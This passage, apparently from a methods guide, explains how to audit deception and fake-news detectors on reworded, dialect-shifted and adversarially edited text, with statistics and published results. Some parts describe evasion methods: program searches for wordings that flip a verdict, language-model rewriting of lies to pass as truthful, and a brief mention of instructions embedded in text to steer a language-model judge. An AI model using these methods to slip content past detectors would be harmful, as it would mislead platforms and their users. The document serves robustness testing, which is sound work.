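Matching didn't remove every other explanation. In a small trial, most human participants also found the mainland reviews easier to rate, so the reviews may differ in how clearly they express an opinion. The users' stated nationality was only a rough guide to their language, since about a quarter of the Taiwanese reviews contained characters outside the traditional set usually used in Taiwan.

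Tang and colleagues also tried machine translation as a quicker way to make pairs. Translating Taiwan Mandarin into Mainland Mandarin improved GPT-4o's predictions, while translating in the other direction gave mixed results. They warn that translation software has its own biases between varieties.

Matched reviews like these have star ratings but no labels for deception. If an auditor can establish that the reviewers stayed at the hotel and presumes them honest, the auditor can still use the pairs to test whether a detector has a higher false positive rate for one variety, but not to measure how many fakes it misses.

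### Checking that meaning and label survive

A variant belongs in the test only if the original's label is still correct for it, and one altered word can be enough to break that. These rewrites are invented:

| Original | Faulty rewrite | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They never charged my card twice. | They charged my card twice. | Lost negation |
| The pool was closed for most of our stay. | The pool was closed for our stay. | Lost qualifier |
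| The porter was funny. | The porter was peculiar. | Changed sentiment |

If the pool opened on the last day, the rewrite has turned an honest sentence into a false one. The test would then count an error against a detector that now flags the sentence, although the mistake is in the rewrite.

Raters have to check a variant's label by comparing the variant with the original and confirming that both make the same claims. They can't check it by judging whether the variant "still sounds deceptive", because people are barely better than chance at detecting deception.

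**Embedding similarity.** Testers often automate this comparison. They turn both texts into embeddings *u* and *v* and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. This similarity depends heavily on topic, and a sentence has the same topic as its negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent to it. Yet eight of nine embedding models placed the original closer to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score. One widely used model gave the paraphrase 0.88 and the negation 0.96.

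Cao then ran the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs. For pairs that people had rated roughly equivalent, the original's embedding was closer to that of its negation than to that of the paraphrase about 52% of the time. Even for the pairs rated most alike, this happened about 23% of the time. So no single threshold will accept all the good paraphrases and reject all the negations.

Longer texts make the problem worse because each word is a smaller part of the text. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about funding for certain grants gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. A tester with a threshold of 0.97 would have rejected the change of emphasis and accepted the reversal.

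**BERTScore** compares texts word by word. It gives each word an embedding that reflects its context, finds the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. If a long review loses one "never", nearly every other word still has a close match, so the average barely changes. Lucas and colleagues accepted variants with a BERTScore above 0.50, and 99.3% passed. A threshold that low may catch garbled output but would rarely catch a missing negation.

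Researchers have trained some metrics to detect negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a sentence encoder trained to separate negated sentences from paraphrases. A tester could also count the negative words in each pair, but that check would wrongly reject the AAE sentence "they don't never make us wait".

**Metrics and dialect.** A metric trained mostly on SAE may treat dialect grammar as a change of meaning. Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2023), in *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text*, developed a way to test for this and found that the leading metrics of the time failed. The test needs three sentences:

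- A: The staff are always friendly, and they never make us wait.
- B: The staff always be friendly, and they don't never make us wait.
- C: The staff are always friendly, and they make us wait.

B restates A in African American English (AAE), and C reverses half of A's meaning. If a metric rates C as close to A as B is, or closer, it is unfit for checking AAE variants. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) applies the same idea to dialects without a fixed spelling, using handmade meaning changes. An auditor can write a few dozen such triples in an afternoon and should do so before trusting any automatic score.

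Variants can fail the filters because they differ too little from the original text. In Lucas and colleagues' data, 99.5% of the Hong Kong English variants passed all the filters, compared with 71.4% of the Chicano English ones. They suggest that SAE-trained metrics penalize small deviations from the standard. A simpler explanation is that two of their filters also reject variants that are identical or nearly identical to the original, and Multi-VALUE often has little to change when it produces Chicano English. When Ziems and colleagues used it on 7,983 questions, it altered only 21.6% of them for Chicano English, compared with 85.4% for Indian English.

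Removing unchanged texts makes a dialect look more troublesome than it is, because it leaves the texts that changed most. Gupta and colleagues discarded any rewrite whose word sequences overlapped too much with the original, to make a harder benchmark. A tester who wants to estimate errors in ordinary use should keep the lightly changed texts.

**Shared feature lists.** A check can also be circular if it scores the same features that the rules used to generate the data. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, trained models on synthetic Korean dialect and measured how much of the benefit of real data they gained. One score counted dialect words from a list, all of which the generating rules could produce. On that kind of score, the synthetic data appeared to deliver 91.8% of the benefit. When Han withheld a fifth of the dialect words from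 the rules and scored only those words, the figure fell to 8.1%. Three measures that didn't use the word list hardly changed.

Checking Multi-VALUE's output against eWAVE has the same problem, because Multi-VALUE's rules come from eWAVE. Chen and colleagues, for example, required at least two eWAVE features to have changed in each dialect variant. That check confirms that the program changed the text, but only speakers of the dialect can confirm that the result is natural.

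People are still the best check on reworded text if the tester gives them specific questions. A rater who scores "overall similarity" can miss that the word "most" was dropped as easily as a metric can, so it is better to ask separately whether the claims, negations, qualifiers, names and numbers match. Two researchers on Chen's team independently labeled 120 variants and agreed every time on whether the request was the same. They agreed only 80% of the time on whether the variant sounded like something a person would type, so judging naturalness probably takes more raters than judging meaning.

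Raters of dialect variants should speak the dialect. Someone who knows only SAE might mark "the staff friendly" as a mistake. Ziems and colleagues used a short grammar survey to confirm that annotators spoke the variety they claimed to speak.

When a variant fails a check, its original must be excluded from the comparison too. In one of Chen's tests, two of 50 conversations had no formal version in the results. The success rate on the original requests was 52.7% with those two conversations and 50.7% without them, so comparing the formal versions with all 50 originals would have overstated the loss from rewording by 2 percentage points.

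### Measuring the difference

The basic measures all come from the same paired results:

- robustness gap = accuracy on originals − accuracy on variants
- flip rate = pairs with different verdicts / all pairs
- worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy on variants among the groups tested
- change in FPR = FPR on variants − FPR on originals
- change in FNR = FNR on variants − FNR on originals

A tester can calculate the gap with F1 or AUC instead of accuracy. The sign needs checking in published work. Lucas and colleagues define the gap as above, so a positive number is a loss, but they report losses in F1 as negative numbers.

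Take an invented test with 500 deceptive and 500 truthful texts, each with one variant:

| | Originals | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive texts flagged | 400 | 325 |
| Truthful texts passed | 400 | 415 |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 740 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% |
| Recall on deceptive texts | 80% | 65% |
| FNR | 20% | 35% |
| FPR | 20% | 17% |

The detector went from right to wrong on 110 of the 1,000 texts and from wrong to right on 50. The robustness gap is therefore 6 points, but the flip rate is 16%, because 160 answers changed. The gap would be zero if the same number of flips were split evenly between the two directions.

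McNemar's test shows whether the imbalance could be due to chance. It ignores the 840 texts whose verdicts stayed the same. If rewording had no overall effect on accuracy, each of the other 160 would be equally likely to go either way, and about 80 would get worse. With *b* texts going from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (110 − 50)² / 160 = 22.5

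Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 22.5 or more about twice in a million. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3.5 to 8.5 points. Two separate samples of 1,000 texts with the same accuracies would give a wider interval, from 2.3 to 9.7, because the samples would also differ in difficulty. With only 100 pairs and the same percentages, the interval would extend about 8 points either side of the estimate, so the tester couldn't rule out a gap of zero.

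This formula is unreliable when few texts change. The exact version of the test, which Chen and colleagues used, calculates the probability directly:

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c

Here *C(b + c, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* texts from *b + c*. If nine texts get worse and two get better, the simple formula gives 4.45, which looks significant at the 5% level, but the exact test gives *p* = 0.065, which is not significant at that level.

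Broken down by class, the 6-point gap consists of two opposite changes. Recall on deceptive texts fell by 15 points, while the FPR improved by 3. If 90 deceptive texts went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, McNemar's statistic is 53.6, so the loss of recall is highly significant. If 20 truthful texts went from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, the statistic is 4.1, so the improvement in FPR is only just significant. This is a serious problem for a site that relies on the detector to catch fakes, although slightly fewer truthful texts would be wrongly flagged.

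The detector flagged 500 of the originals but only 410 of the variants. Lowering the threshold would flag more variants, but it would recover only about one of the 6 lost points of accuracy, because rewording has also made the two classes harder to tell apart. This estimate assumes that the scores in each class are bell-shaped and equally spread. The gap between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations, then falls from 1.68 on the originals to 1.34 on the variants. By the formula used earlier for single cues, accuracy on the variants at the best threshold would be Φ(1.34/2), or about 75%.

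The average gap can hide a larger gap for one group. Suppose that 200 of the variants were in AAE and the other 800 were SAE paraphrases, and that the detector was 80% accurate on the originals of both. If it classifies 120 of the AAE variants and 620 of the SAE paraphrases correctly, its accuracy is 60% on AAE and 77.5% on SAE. The average gap is still 6 points, but the gap for AAE is 20.

Worst-group accuracy can also make a detector look worse than it is, because the lowest of many estimates is often low by chance. If a detector were exactly 80% accurate on each of 50 dialects and the tester used a separate sample of 100 texts for each, the lowest result would typically be around 71%. A tester should measure the apparent worst group again on fresh texts before drawing conclusions about its speakers.

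Some detectors, especially zero-shot models, can give different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next. Running the originals twice shows how many verdicts flip without any rewording. If 5% change between identical runs, a flip rate of 16% on the variants overstates the effect of rewording. Chen and colleagues ran their less predictable systems three times per condition and averaged the results for each item before comparing them.

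Several variants of one text don't count as separate evidence, because they share its topic and difficulty. To get a confidence interval, the tester can use the bootstrap method, which involves drawing originals at random with replacement, taking all the variants of each one drawn, recalculating the gap, and repeating this thousands of times.

### Faults in the design and how they show

Most of these faults are visible in the data or the results, even if the vendor's report doesn't mention them.

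- **Rewriting only one class.** If the tester rewords only the fakes, rewording becomes an artifact. A simple classifier trained to recognize reworded text will then separate the classes almost perfectly. The results also have no flips at all in the untouched class. In the worked example, a tester who reworded only the deceptive texts would never have learned that the FPR changed.

- **Putting variants of one text in both the training and the test set.** The detector can then recognize the content and recall its label. Its accuracy will be high on variants of texts it trained on and much lower on variants of new ones. To prevent this, the tester should split the originals first and keep every variant with its original.

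- **Changing the length.** Rewriters often shorten or pad a text, and a detector may respond to that alone. The sign is that flips become more common as the change in length grows. Chen and colleagues found such a pattern when they padded email requests. A keyword search still found the right email for 95.7% of the requests with the least padding, but for only 44.6% of those with the most. A tester can compare flip rates among pairs of nearly equal length to see what remains.

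- **Counting refusals as errors.** A zero-shot model may decline to answer, and some of those tested by Lucas and colleagues did so on up to 98% of dialect texts. Suppose that a detector is 80% accurate on the originals, refuses 100 of 1,000 variants and gets 720 of the other 900 right. It is still 80% accurate when it answers, but the score falls to 72% if refusals count as errors. A large drop in accuracy with no rise in wrong answers points to this fault. The refusals matter to users, so the report should state their rate separately.

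- **Testing only texts that the detector had right.** This is common in research on deliberate attacks, where the aim is to break a correct verdict. Accuracy on the originals is then 100% by construction and can only fall, even if the detector is merely inconsistent. In the worked example, 110 of the 800 correct verdicts became wrong, an apparent loss of 13.75 points instead of 6. The giveaway is a table with no texts going from wrong to right.

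- **Reporting only the average.** A single accuracy figure for each condition could come from a detector that misses more fakes, flags more honest writers or fails one dialect badly. Anyone who has run a paired test already has the counts of right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right verdicts for each class and group, so an auditor can ask the vendor for them.

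## Testing news and claim detectors on reworded text

Tests of news detectors range from swapping a few characters to rewriting the whole text with a language model. Most of these detectors learned from labels that mark a text as false or its source as unreliable, so the tests show how much a detector depends on the way a text is written, but give much less evidence of whether it could detect lying.

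### Small edits to characters and words

*Evaluating Deception Detection Model Robustness To Linguistic Variation* (Glenski, Ayton and colleagues, 2021) was an early systematic test. It used tweets with images from news accounts in 2016. The detectors sorted 54,500 tweets into trustworthy news, propaganda and disinformation in one task, and 2,500 into clickbait, hoax, satire and conspiracy in the other. Each tweet got its label from the account that posted it, so a false tweet from a reputable outlet still counted as trustworthy. The detectors combined the text with word-list counts and the image. Each used either GloVe, which gives every word one fixed embedding, or ELMo or BERT, which adjust a word's embedding to its context.

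The researchers altered only the text. In one version, they replaced a random quarter of the characters with visually identical ones. This changes about three in four five-letter words (1 − 0.75⁵), which then no longer match the words the detector learned. In the other version, they replaced a quarter of the words with close neighbours in embedding space, which are often synonyms but can also be opposites, such as "rise" and "fall".

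For detectors trained on ordinary tweets, the table shows the relative increase in errors: (errors on altered text − errors on originals) / errors on originals.

| Task | Alteration | BERT | ELMo | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes | Characters | +36% | +34% | +33% |
| Three classes | Words | +37% | +37% | +38% |
| Four classes | Characters | +14% | +52% | 0% |
| Four classes | Words | +5% | +53% | +6% |

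These percentages are relative increases in the error rate, not percentage points. A 37% increase could take an error rate from 10% to 13.7%, or from 40% to 54.8%.

Glenski and colleagues conclude that character changes do more damage than word changes, but the table only weakly supports this, since word changes did slightly more damage on the larger task. The main evidence for their conclusion comes from the wider set of detectors they tested, where character changes produced the highest error rates on both tasks and the higher median error rate on the four-class task.

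Character changes were also harder to notice from the detector's confidence scores. Confidence dropped on tweets with altered words, so a moderator could have sent the uncertain ones for review, but it still peaked close to 100% on tweets with altered characters.

As a defence, the researchers trained detectors on altered tweets. When they altered half the training set, errors on the three-class task stayed within 3% of the original level, but errors on the four-class task were still 10% to 36% higher. A majority vote among detectors was more consistent. The best ensemble combined three detectors, one trained with no altered characters, one with altered characters in half its tweets, and one with altered characters in all of them. Its errors changed by between −8% and +7% on the three-class task and rose by 2% to 17% on the four-class task. A five-detector ensemble that also included training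 on altered words was among the best.

When detectors trained only on tweets with altered words misclassified such tweets on the three-class task, they were more than 90% confident in 85.7% of the errors. A site that lets its detector act without human review above 90% confidence would act on most of these errors. The ELMo version of these detectors made almost no confident errors, and the ensembles made few.

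Random edits say little about a person who keeps trying until a false story gets through. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a benchmark called BODEGA for that case. It covers hyperpartisan news, propaganda, rumours and the checking of claims against evidence, with about 400 texts per task to attack. An attacking program tries small changes to each text and keeps the best candidate. As *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) explains, the score for each text is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

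BODEGA score = verdict changed × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

If the verdict changes and the similarities are 0.8 and 0.9, the score is their product, 0.72. A full paraphrase shares few characters with the original, so it gets a low score even if it keeps the meaning and changes the verdict.

The search also makes a detector look much worse than testing it on ordinary rewording would. In one published example, the program tried 26 versions of a sentence. If each version had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, the search would succeed 74% of the time. The successful version replaced "Despite the hysteria of the left" with "Given the hysteria of the left". The detector had labeled the original as propaganda with 95% confidence, and it labeled the new version as not propaganda with 55% confidence. The change did alter the meaning, because "despite" and "given"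 relate the phrase to the rest of the sentence in opposite ways, but the loaded word "hysteria" is still there and the propaganda label still fits.

Newer models still have this problem. Przybyła and colleagues found that attacks on GEMMA, a family of open language models from Google, were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. The GEMMA models in the 2024 follow-up had 2 and 7 billion parameters. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes a shared task that used BERT, RoBERTa and an older kind of network. These results don't measure how the largest current models behave as zero-shot detectors.

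According to the survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a text can contain instructions aimed at a language model that judges it directly. If the detector also plans its own searches and uses tools, an adversary can target the evidence it retrieves. Auditors have to test the whole process, because two wordings of the same claim may lead such a system to different evidence.

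### Full paraphrases of COVID-19 news

Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, tested 17 detectors on full paraphrases. Five were neural networks, including fine-tuned BERT, T5 and Llama models, and the other twelve combined simple statistical methods with word counts or word embeddings. One dataset contained 5,524 real and 5,030 fake items about COVID-19. Three language models (GPT, Llama and the older Pegasus) paraphrased both the real and the fake items. The table gives F1 for five of the detectors.

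| Detector | Original | GPT | Llama | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.877 |
| Llama | 0.939 | 0.918 | 0.927 | 0.879 |
| Support vector machine, weighted word counts | 0.921 | 0.908 | 0.896 | 0.864 |
| Support vector machine, word embeddings | 0.874 | 0.866 | 0.854 | 0.840 |
| Decision tree, weighted word counts | 0.846 | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.786 |

All 17 detectors did worse on all three sets of paraphrases. They lost 1 to 5 points on GPT's paraphrases and 3 to 7 on Pegasus's. BERT lost 5 points on the Pegasus versions. Its error rate rose from 7.0% to 12.3%, a 76% increase on the relative measure that Glenski and colleagues used.

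A detector that loses fewer points on reworded text may still be the worse choice. The support vector machine (a standard statistical classifier) lost 3.4 points on Pegasus text with word embeddings and 5.7 with weighted word counts. It still scored higher on that text with weighted word counts, because its score on the original text was higher.

Das and Dodge present the losses as evidence that paraphrased fake news is harder to detect. But their scores combine results for real and fake news, so some or all of the extra errors could be real news mislabeled as fake.

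### When a paraphrase changes the message

Some of the loss may have occurred because the paraphrasers changed the content as well as the wording. By BERTScore, GPT's COVID-19 paraphrases were the closest to the originals, Llama's were slightly less close, and Pegasus's were much further away, 1.78 standard deviations from GPT's. BERT's losses increased in the same order, as one would expect if Pegasus had dropped or distorted some of the content that the detector was using. The GPT results are therefore the best estimate of the effect of rewording alone, and they show the smallest loss for most of the detectors.

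A high BERTScore doesn't prove that a paraphrase kept the original message. Das and Dodge examined a fake item that BERT classified correctly until Llama paraphrased it. They used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a classification. In the original, words such as "hoax" and "misinformation" pushed the classification towards fake. The paraphrase read more like a helpful tip about verifying accuracy, and BERT classified it as true.

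To see how common this was, they measured the shift in sentiment:

S = (Pₕ − Nₕ) − (Pₗ − Nₗ)

*P* and *N* are a sentiment analyser's positive and negative scores for the human original (*h*) and the language model's version (*l*). The example went from 0.01 positive and 0.58 negative to 0.21 positive and 0.08 negative, so *S* is −0.70. Among GPT's paraphrases of the COVID-19 items, 6.86% had a shift larger than 0.5 in either direction and 0.45% had one larger than 1. A shift larger than 1 means the overall tone crossed from positive to negative or the reverse. A shift above 0.5 can leave the tone positive, as when the overall score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, though Das and Dodge think it probably also means the tone crossed.

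This weakens the claim that the paraphrases preserved meaning. A sentiment score can't show whether a rewrite kept the false claim. If a rewrite turns a false warning into general advice, the "fake" label may no longer be correct, and a detector that now labels the text real may be right. If the rewrite changed only the tone, the detector has failed.

BERT lost only 0.8 points on GPT's versions, so errors on the 6.86% of texts whose sentiment shifted could account for the whole loss. Their actual share is unknown because Das and Dodge did not compare how often verdicts flipped in shifted and unshifted pairs. An auditor with the paired verdicts could do so in a few minutes. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) has language models change sentiment deliberately and treats this as a separate attack from changing publisher style.

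### A score with no room to fall

The other dataset in the study, LIAR, consists of short political statements that PolitiFact graded on a six-step scale. The results on LIAR showed no consistent pattern. BERT's F1 rose from 0.232 on the originals to 0.251 on GPT's paraphrases, while the F1 of an LSTM, an older type of neural network, fell from 0.258 to 0.229. GPT's paraphrases raised accuracy for 11 detectors and lowered it for six, while Pegasus's raised it for four and lowered it for 13.

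(Accuracy is the safer measure here. In the results for paraphrases, recall almost always equals accuracy, which happens when a program weights each class by its size. For most of the detectors the two differ on the originals. The F1 scores for originals and paraphrases may therefore be different kinds of average.)

The detectors were too inaccurate on the original LIAR statements for their results to show that they were robust. The best detector, T5, was right 27.4% of the time on the originals, compared with 20.7% for a program that always answered "half true", the most common grade. Some detectors did worse than that program.

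Suppose that a detector can really grade a share *s* of the statements and is right on the rest at the rate *g* of a program that always picks the largest class. Then

accuracy = s + (1 − s) × g

For T5 on LIAR, *s* is about 8%. If paraphrasing destroyed half of that ability, accuracy would fall by only 3.4 points. With 1,000 statements, sampling error can move an accuracy of 25% by 2.7 points in either direction, so even a loss that severe would be hard to detect. For BERT on the COVID-19 items, *s* was about 85%, and losing half of that would have lowered accuracy by 20 points.

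For a weak detector, the flip rate (how often rewording changes the verdict) is somewhat more informative than the gap between its scores on original and reworded texts. But it would show only that the verdicts are unstable, not that rewording had destroyed an ability to recognise falsehood, since the detector barely had one. An auditor should first confirm that, on the original texts, the detector clearly beats a program that always guesses the most common class, and treat a small gap as meaningless if it doesn't.

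### Machine style mistaken for falsehood

*Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, by Su, Zhuo and colleagues, shows the direction of the error. The researchers had ChatGPT write fake articles from the titles and summaries of existing fake stories. Their larger dataset, GossipCop++, contains 4,084 of these articles, 4,084 human-written fake articles and 4,169 human-written real ones, mostly about celebrities. They fine-tuned ten detectors on mixtures like this, then tested them on real news that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The table gives the percentage of articles that three of the detectors classified correctly.

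| Detector | Real, human | Fake, human | Fake, ChatGPT | Real, paraphrased by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 80.9 | 78.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 |
| BERT-Large | 87.4 | 70.1 | 99.4 | 52.6 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 92.6 | 67.6 | 99.9 | 38.4 |

RoBERTa-Large flagged 19% of the real, human-written articles as fake, and 76% after ChatGPT paraphrased them. Across all ten detectors, the false positive rate ranged from 7% to 20% on human-written real news and from 42% to 76% on the paraphrases.

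This happened because every machine-written article in the training data was fake, so the detectors learned to associate ChatGPT's writing with falsehood. This is also why they scored almost perfectly on ChatGPT's fakes. The researchers acknowledge that a detector with different training data might not have this bias.

Two of the researchers rated 100 pairs of originals and paraphrases from each of two datasets, and gave the originals and paraphrases almost identical scores for readability, authenticity and news style. These raters were not independent, and their scores don't show that the paraphrases preserved every claim. Still, badly written paraphrases seem unlikely to have caused the false alarms.

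Removing the features that differed between human and machine fakes helped only partly. When the researchers dropped them from a logistic regression trained on measures of style, complexity and tone, accuracy on ChatGPT's fakes fell from 95.8% to 86.5% and accuracy on human fakes rose from 47.3% to 53.9%. But the share of real human articles that the model classified as real fell from 77.1% to 71.5%, so more honest journalists would have had their work flagged as fake.

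Adding ChatGPT's paraphrases of real news to the training data worked better. RoBERTa-Large then classified 90.7% of these paraphrases correctly, up from 24.2%. All ten detectors also caught more of the human-written fakes in GossipCop++, by 6 to 13 percentage points. The comparison before and after retraining leaves out human-written real news and ChatGPT's fakes. A detector can catch more human-written fakes by flagging more human writing in general, so a buyer should ask for the false positive rate on human-written real news after retraining.

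The bias may also depend on genre. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) examines language models that doubt real entertainment stories. Earlier results made style a plausible but unproven explanation, so the paper swaps the style of the stories to test whether style alone accounts for the doubt.

### Why rewording can raise or lower detection

A paraphraser replaces the author's style with its own. How this affects the verdict depends on whether the detector learned to recognize human style, machine style or content.

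A detector trained on human-written news can learn to flag insults and exclamation marks if they were more common in the fake stories. A language model asked to paraphrase those stories neutrally will probably remove them, so the detector will miss more fakes. This fits the observation in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) that methods built for human-written fake news do significantly worse on machine-written fake news.

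If a detector has instead learned to treat machine style as a sign of fake news, paraphrasing raises detection. It flags nearly every reworded fake, but also much of the reworded real news. A tester who paraphrased only the fakes would see recall improve and might recommend paraphrasing everything before classification. Differences in training data can explain why one set of detectors missed machine-written fakes while another caught almost all of them.

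A detector that judges content should give the same verdict when a text is reworded but its claims stay the same. A stable verdict doesn't prove that the detector uses the claims, however. A detector that looks only at a tweet's image would have a flip rate of zero when the text is paraphrased. *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models* (2022) therefore tests whether verdicts change when the meaning of a text is altered. Its BERT detectors, trained on LIAR and on another fake news collection, failed to respond to such changes. An auditor can combine the two tests by both paraphrasing and reversing a factual claim, then checking that the verdict stays the same after the paraphrase and changes after the reversal.

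Writing style seems to be better evidence of the kind of outlet than of falsehood. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* cites a 2018 experiment in which stylistic features separated hyperpartisan from mainstream news with an F1 of 0.78, but fake from real news with an F1 of only 0.46.

### Finding the fact-check for an edited claim

Some systems look for an existing fact-check of the same claim instead of judging truth from wording. They can still fail, because they have to recognise the claim after people have edited it. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Claims Evolve* with six kinds of edit: changed capitalisation, typos, negation, replaced names, language-model rewrites and changes of dialect.

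What counts as a valid variant depends on the task. One of their examples changes "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" to "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu". This edit could change the correct label for a detector that classifies claims as true or false, but a system that searches for fact-checks should still return the same result, because one fact-check answers both versions. An embedding that places a sentence close to its negation is therefore poor at checking whether a paraphrase preserves meaning, but it can help with this kind of search.

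GPT-4o wrote five candidate variants for each edit and then checked them. When people reviewed a sample, every variant GPT-4o had accepted was valid, but GPT-4o had also rejected about 44% of the valid variants. The test may therefore leave out some of the more unusual edits that real users make.

The systems turn the claim and the fact-checks into embeddings and rank the fact-checks by similarity to the claim. The measure is mean average precision over the first 20 results. A claim with one correct fact-check scores 1 if that fact-check ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on, or 0 if it isn't in the first 20. The table shows how much the mean score changes after editing, in points (hundredths), for tweets matched with short fact-checked claims.

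| Edit | all-distilroberta-v1 | sentence-t5-large | SFR-Embedding-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | −35.4 | −9.9 | −0.6 |
| Heavier typos | −13.9 | −5.4 | −0.5 |
| One negation | +1.8 | −27.2 | −1.2 |
| All names replaced | −5.4 | −5.4 | −1.1 |
| Heavier rewrite by a language model | +5.3 | +1.7 | +0.7 |

The model in the last column is built on Mistral-7B, a much larger language model than the other two use. The character changes, which Glenski and colleagues meant to represent accidental misspellings, hardly affected it. BODEGA's results for GEMMA suggest that larger models are not more robust, but BODEGA used a program to search for each detector's weak spots, while Glenski and colleagues made the same edits for every model. A larger model can cope well with ordinary noise and still fail when a program searches for its weak spots.

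The distilroberta model treats "APPLE" and "apple" as different words, so converting all text to lower case would remove most of the loss caused by changes in capitalization. The researchers suspect that sentence-t5-large is sensitive to negation because its training pushed the embeddings of contradictory sentences apart.

Rewriting by a language model slightly improved the search, perhaps because it brought the wording of informal tweets closer to that of a fact-check, but the benefit was unreliable. When the targets were full fact-check articles, heavier rewrites lowered the score of one widely used model, all-mpnet-base-v2, by 9.2 points. Replacing all the names lowered even the Mistral-based model's score by 9.4 points.

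Many search systems add a reranker, a slower model that re-sorts the top results. When a reranker re-sorted the first 50 results, sentence-t5-large lost 18.5 points to negation, compared with 27.2 without one. The Mistral-based model's loss grew from 1.2 to 6.4 points because the reranker was also sensitive to negation, an effect that would not have shown up in a test of the embedding alone.

Magomere and colleagues also tried to make all-mpnet-base-v2 more robust. It scored 0.76 on the original claims and 0.68 on versions with typos. Fine-tuning on matched pairs of claims and fact-checks raised the scores to 0.90 and 0.77, which widened the gap from 8 to 13 points. Without fine-tuning, having GPT-4o rewrite each incoming claim in a standard form gave 0.77 on the originals and 0.78 on the versions with typos. Combining the two methods gave 0.89 on both.

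The repairs helped less on unfamiliar material. On 721 longer claims from a different period and platform, the combined repairs raised the score from 0.53 to 0.62. NV-Embed-v2, another large embedding model based on Mistral-7B, scored 0.64 without any repair, but it takes more storage and runs more slowly.

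## Testing lie detectors on rewritten personal statements

Tests on personal statements come closer to lie detection than tests on news, because the label depends on what the writer knows about their own life. Two recent studies rewrote such statements and ran detectors on the rewritten versions. The studies are not independent, because they used the same collection of stories and have three authors in common.

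### Remembered and imagined stories

Sap, Horvitz and colleagues explain how they built the collection, called Hippocorpus, in *Recollection versus Imagination* (2020). Crowd workers in the US wrote 15 to 25 sentences about a memorable event from the past six months and summed it up in two or three sentences. Other workers each received one of these summaries and wrote an imagined story to fit it. This produced 2,779 remembered stories and 2,756 imagined ones. Both groups came from the same marketplace and wrote about the same events, so source and topic are much weaker clues here than in the hotel reviews.

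The imagined stories can only loosely be called lies. Their writers knew the events hadn't happened to them, but they had been asked for fiction and had no one to mislead. A detector trained on Hippocorpus learns to separate invention from memory, which is only part of lying. The labels are also reliable only if the writers followed instructions. Someone asked to imagine a wedding may describe one they went to, and someone asked to recall a wedding may embellish it. In datasets of this kind, researchers assign people to lie or tell the truth but can't check the result. Loconte and colleagues estimate that detectors score about 6 points higher on such data than on data with verifiable statements.

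Honest accounts of one event also change over time. Two to three months later, Sap's team asked the writers of the remembered stories to tell them again, and collected 1,319 retellings. They then measured how much the earlier part of a story helps a language model predict each sentence:

flow = [log p(sentence | topic, earlier sentences) − log p(sentence | topic)] / length of sentence

Imagined stories scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than remembered ones, perhaps because people who invent a story build each sentence on the last. The retellings had also scored higher, by 0.17. *Imagined versus Remembered Stories* (Sap, Smith and colleagues, 2022) found the same order with a much larger language model. An honest person's second account may therefore look slightly more invented than their first. An auditor could check whether this affects a detector by running it on honest people's first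 and second accounts and comparing the false positive rates, provided neither set was in the training data.

### Rewriting only the lies

In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested detectors on 505 of the stories, 243 remembered and 262 imagined. GPT-4-turbo rewrote only the imagined stories, to make them seem truthful to human readers.

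The researchers tested a fine-tuned language model and a simpler word-count model. They also recruited 981 people. Some rated how truthful the stories seemed, while others rated only how detailed they were. Earlier research had found that ratings of detail separate lies from truths better than direct judgments of truthfulness do.

| Judge | Measure | With original lies | With rewritten lies |
|---|---|---|---|
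| Fine-tuned model | Accuracy | 78% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned model | Recall on lies | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned model | AUC | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Word-count model | Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Word-count model | AUC | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| People rating truthfulness | AUC | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| People rating detail | AUC | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The fine-tuned model missed 20% of the original lies and 35% of the rewritten ones. The word-count model flagged 54% of the honest stories and about two thirds of all the stories. A detector that flags this much will catch most lies however they are worded, which makes it look more robust to rewriting. In a second study, the researchers tailored the rewriting to the word-count model, and its accuracy fell to 51%, which is chance.

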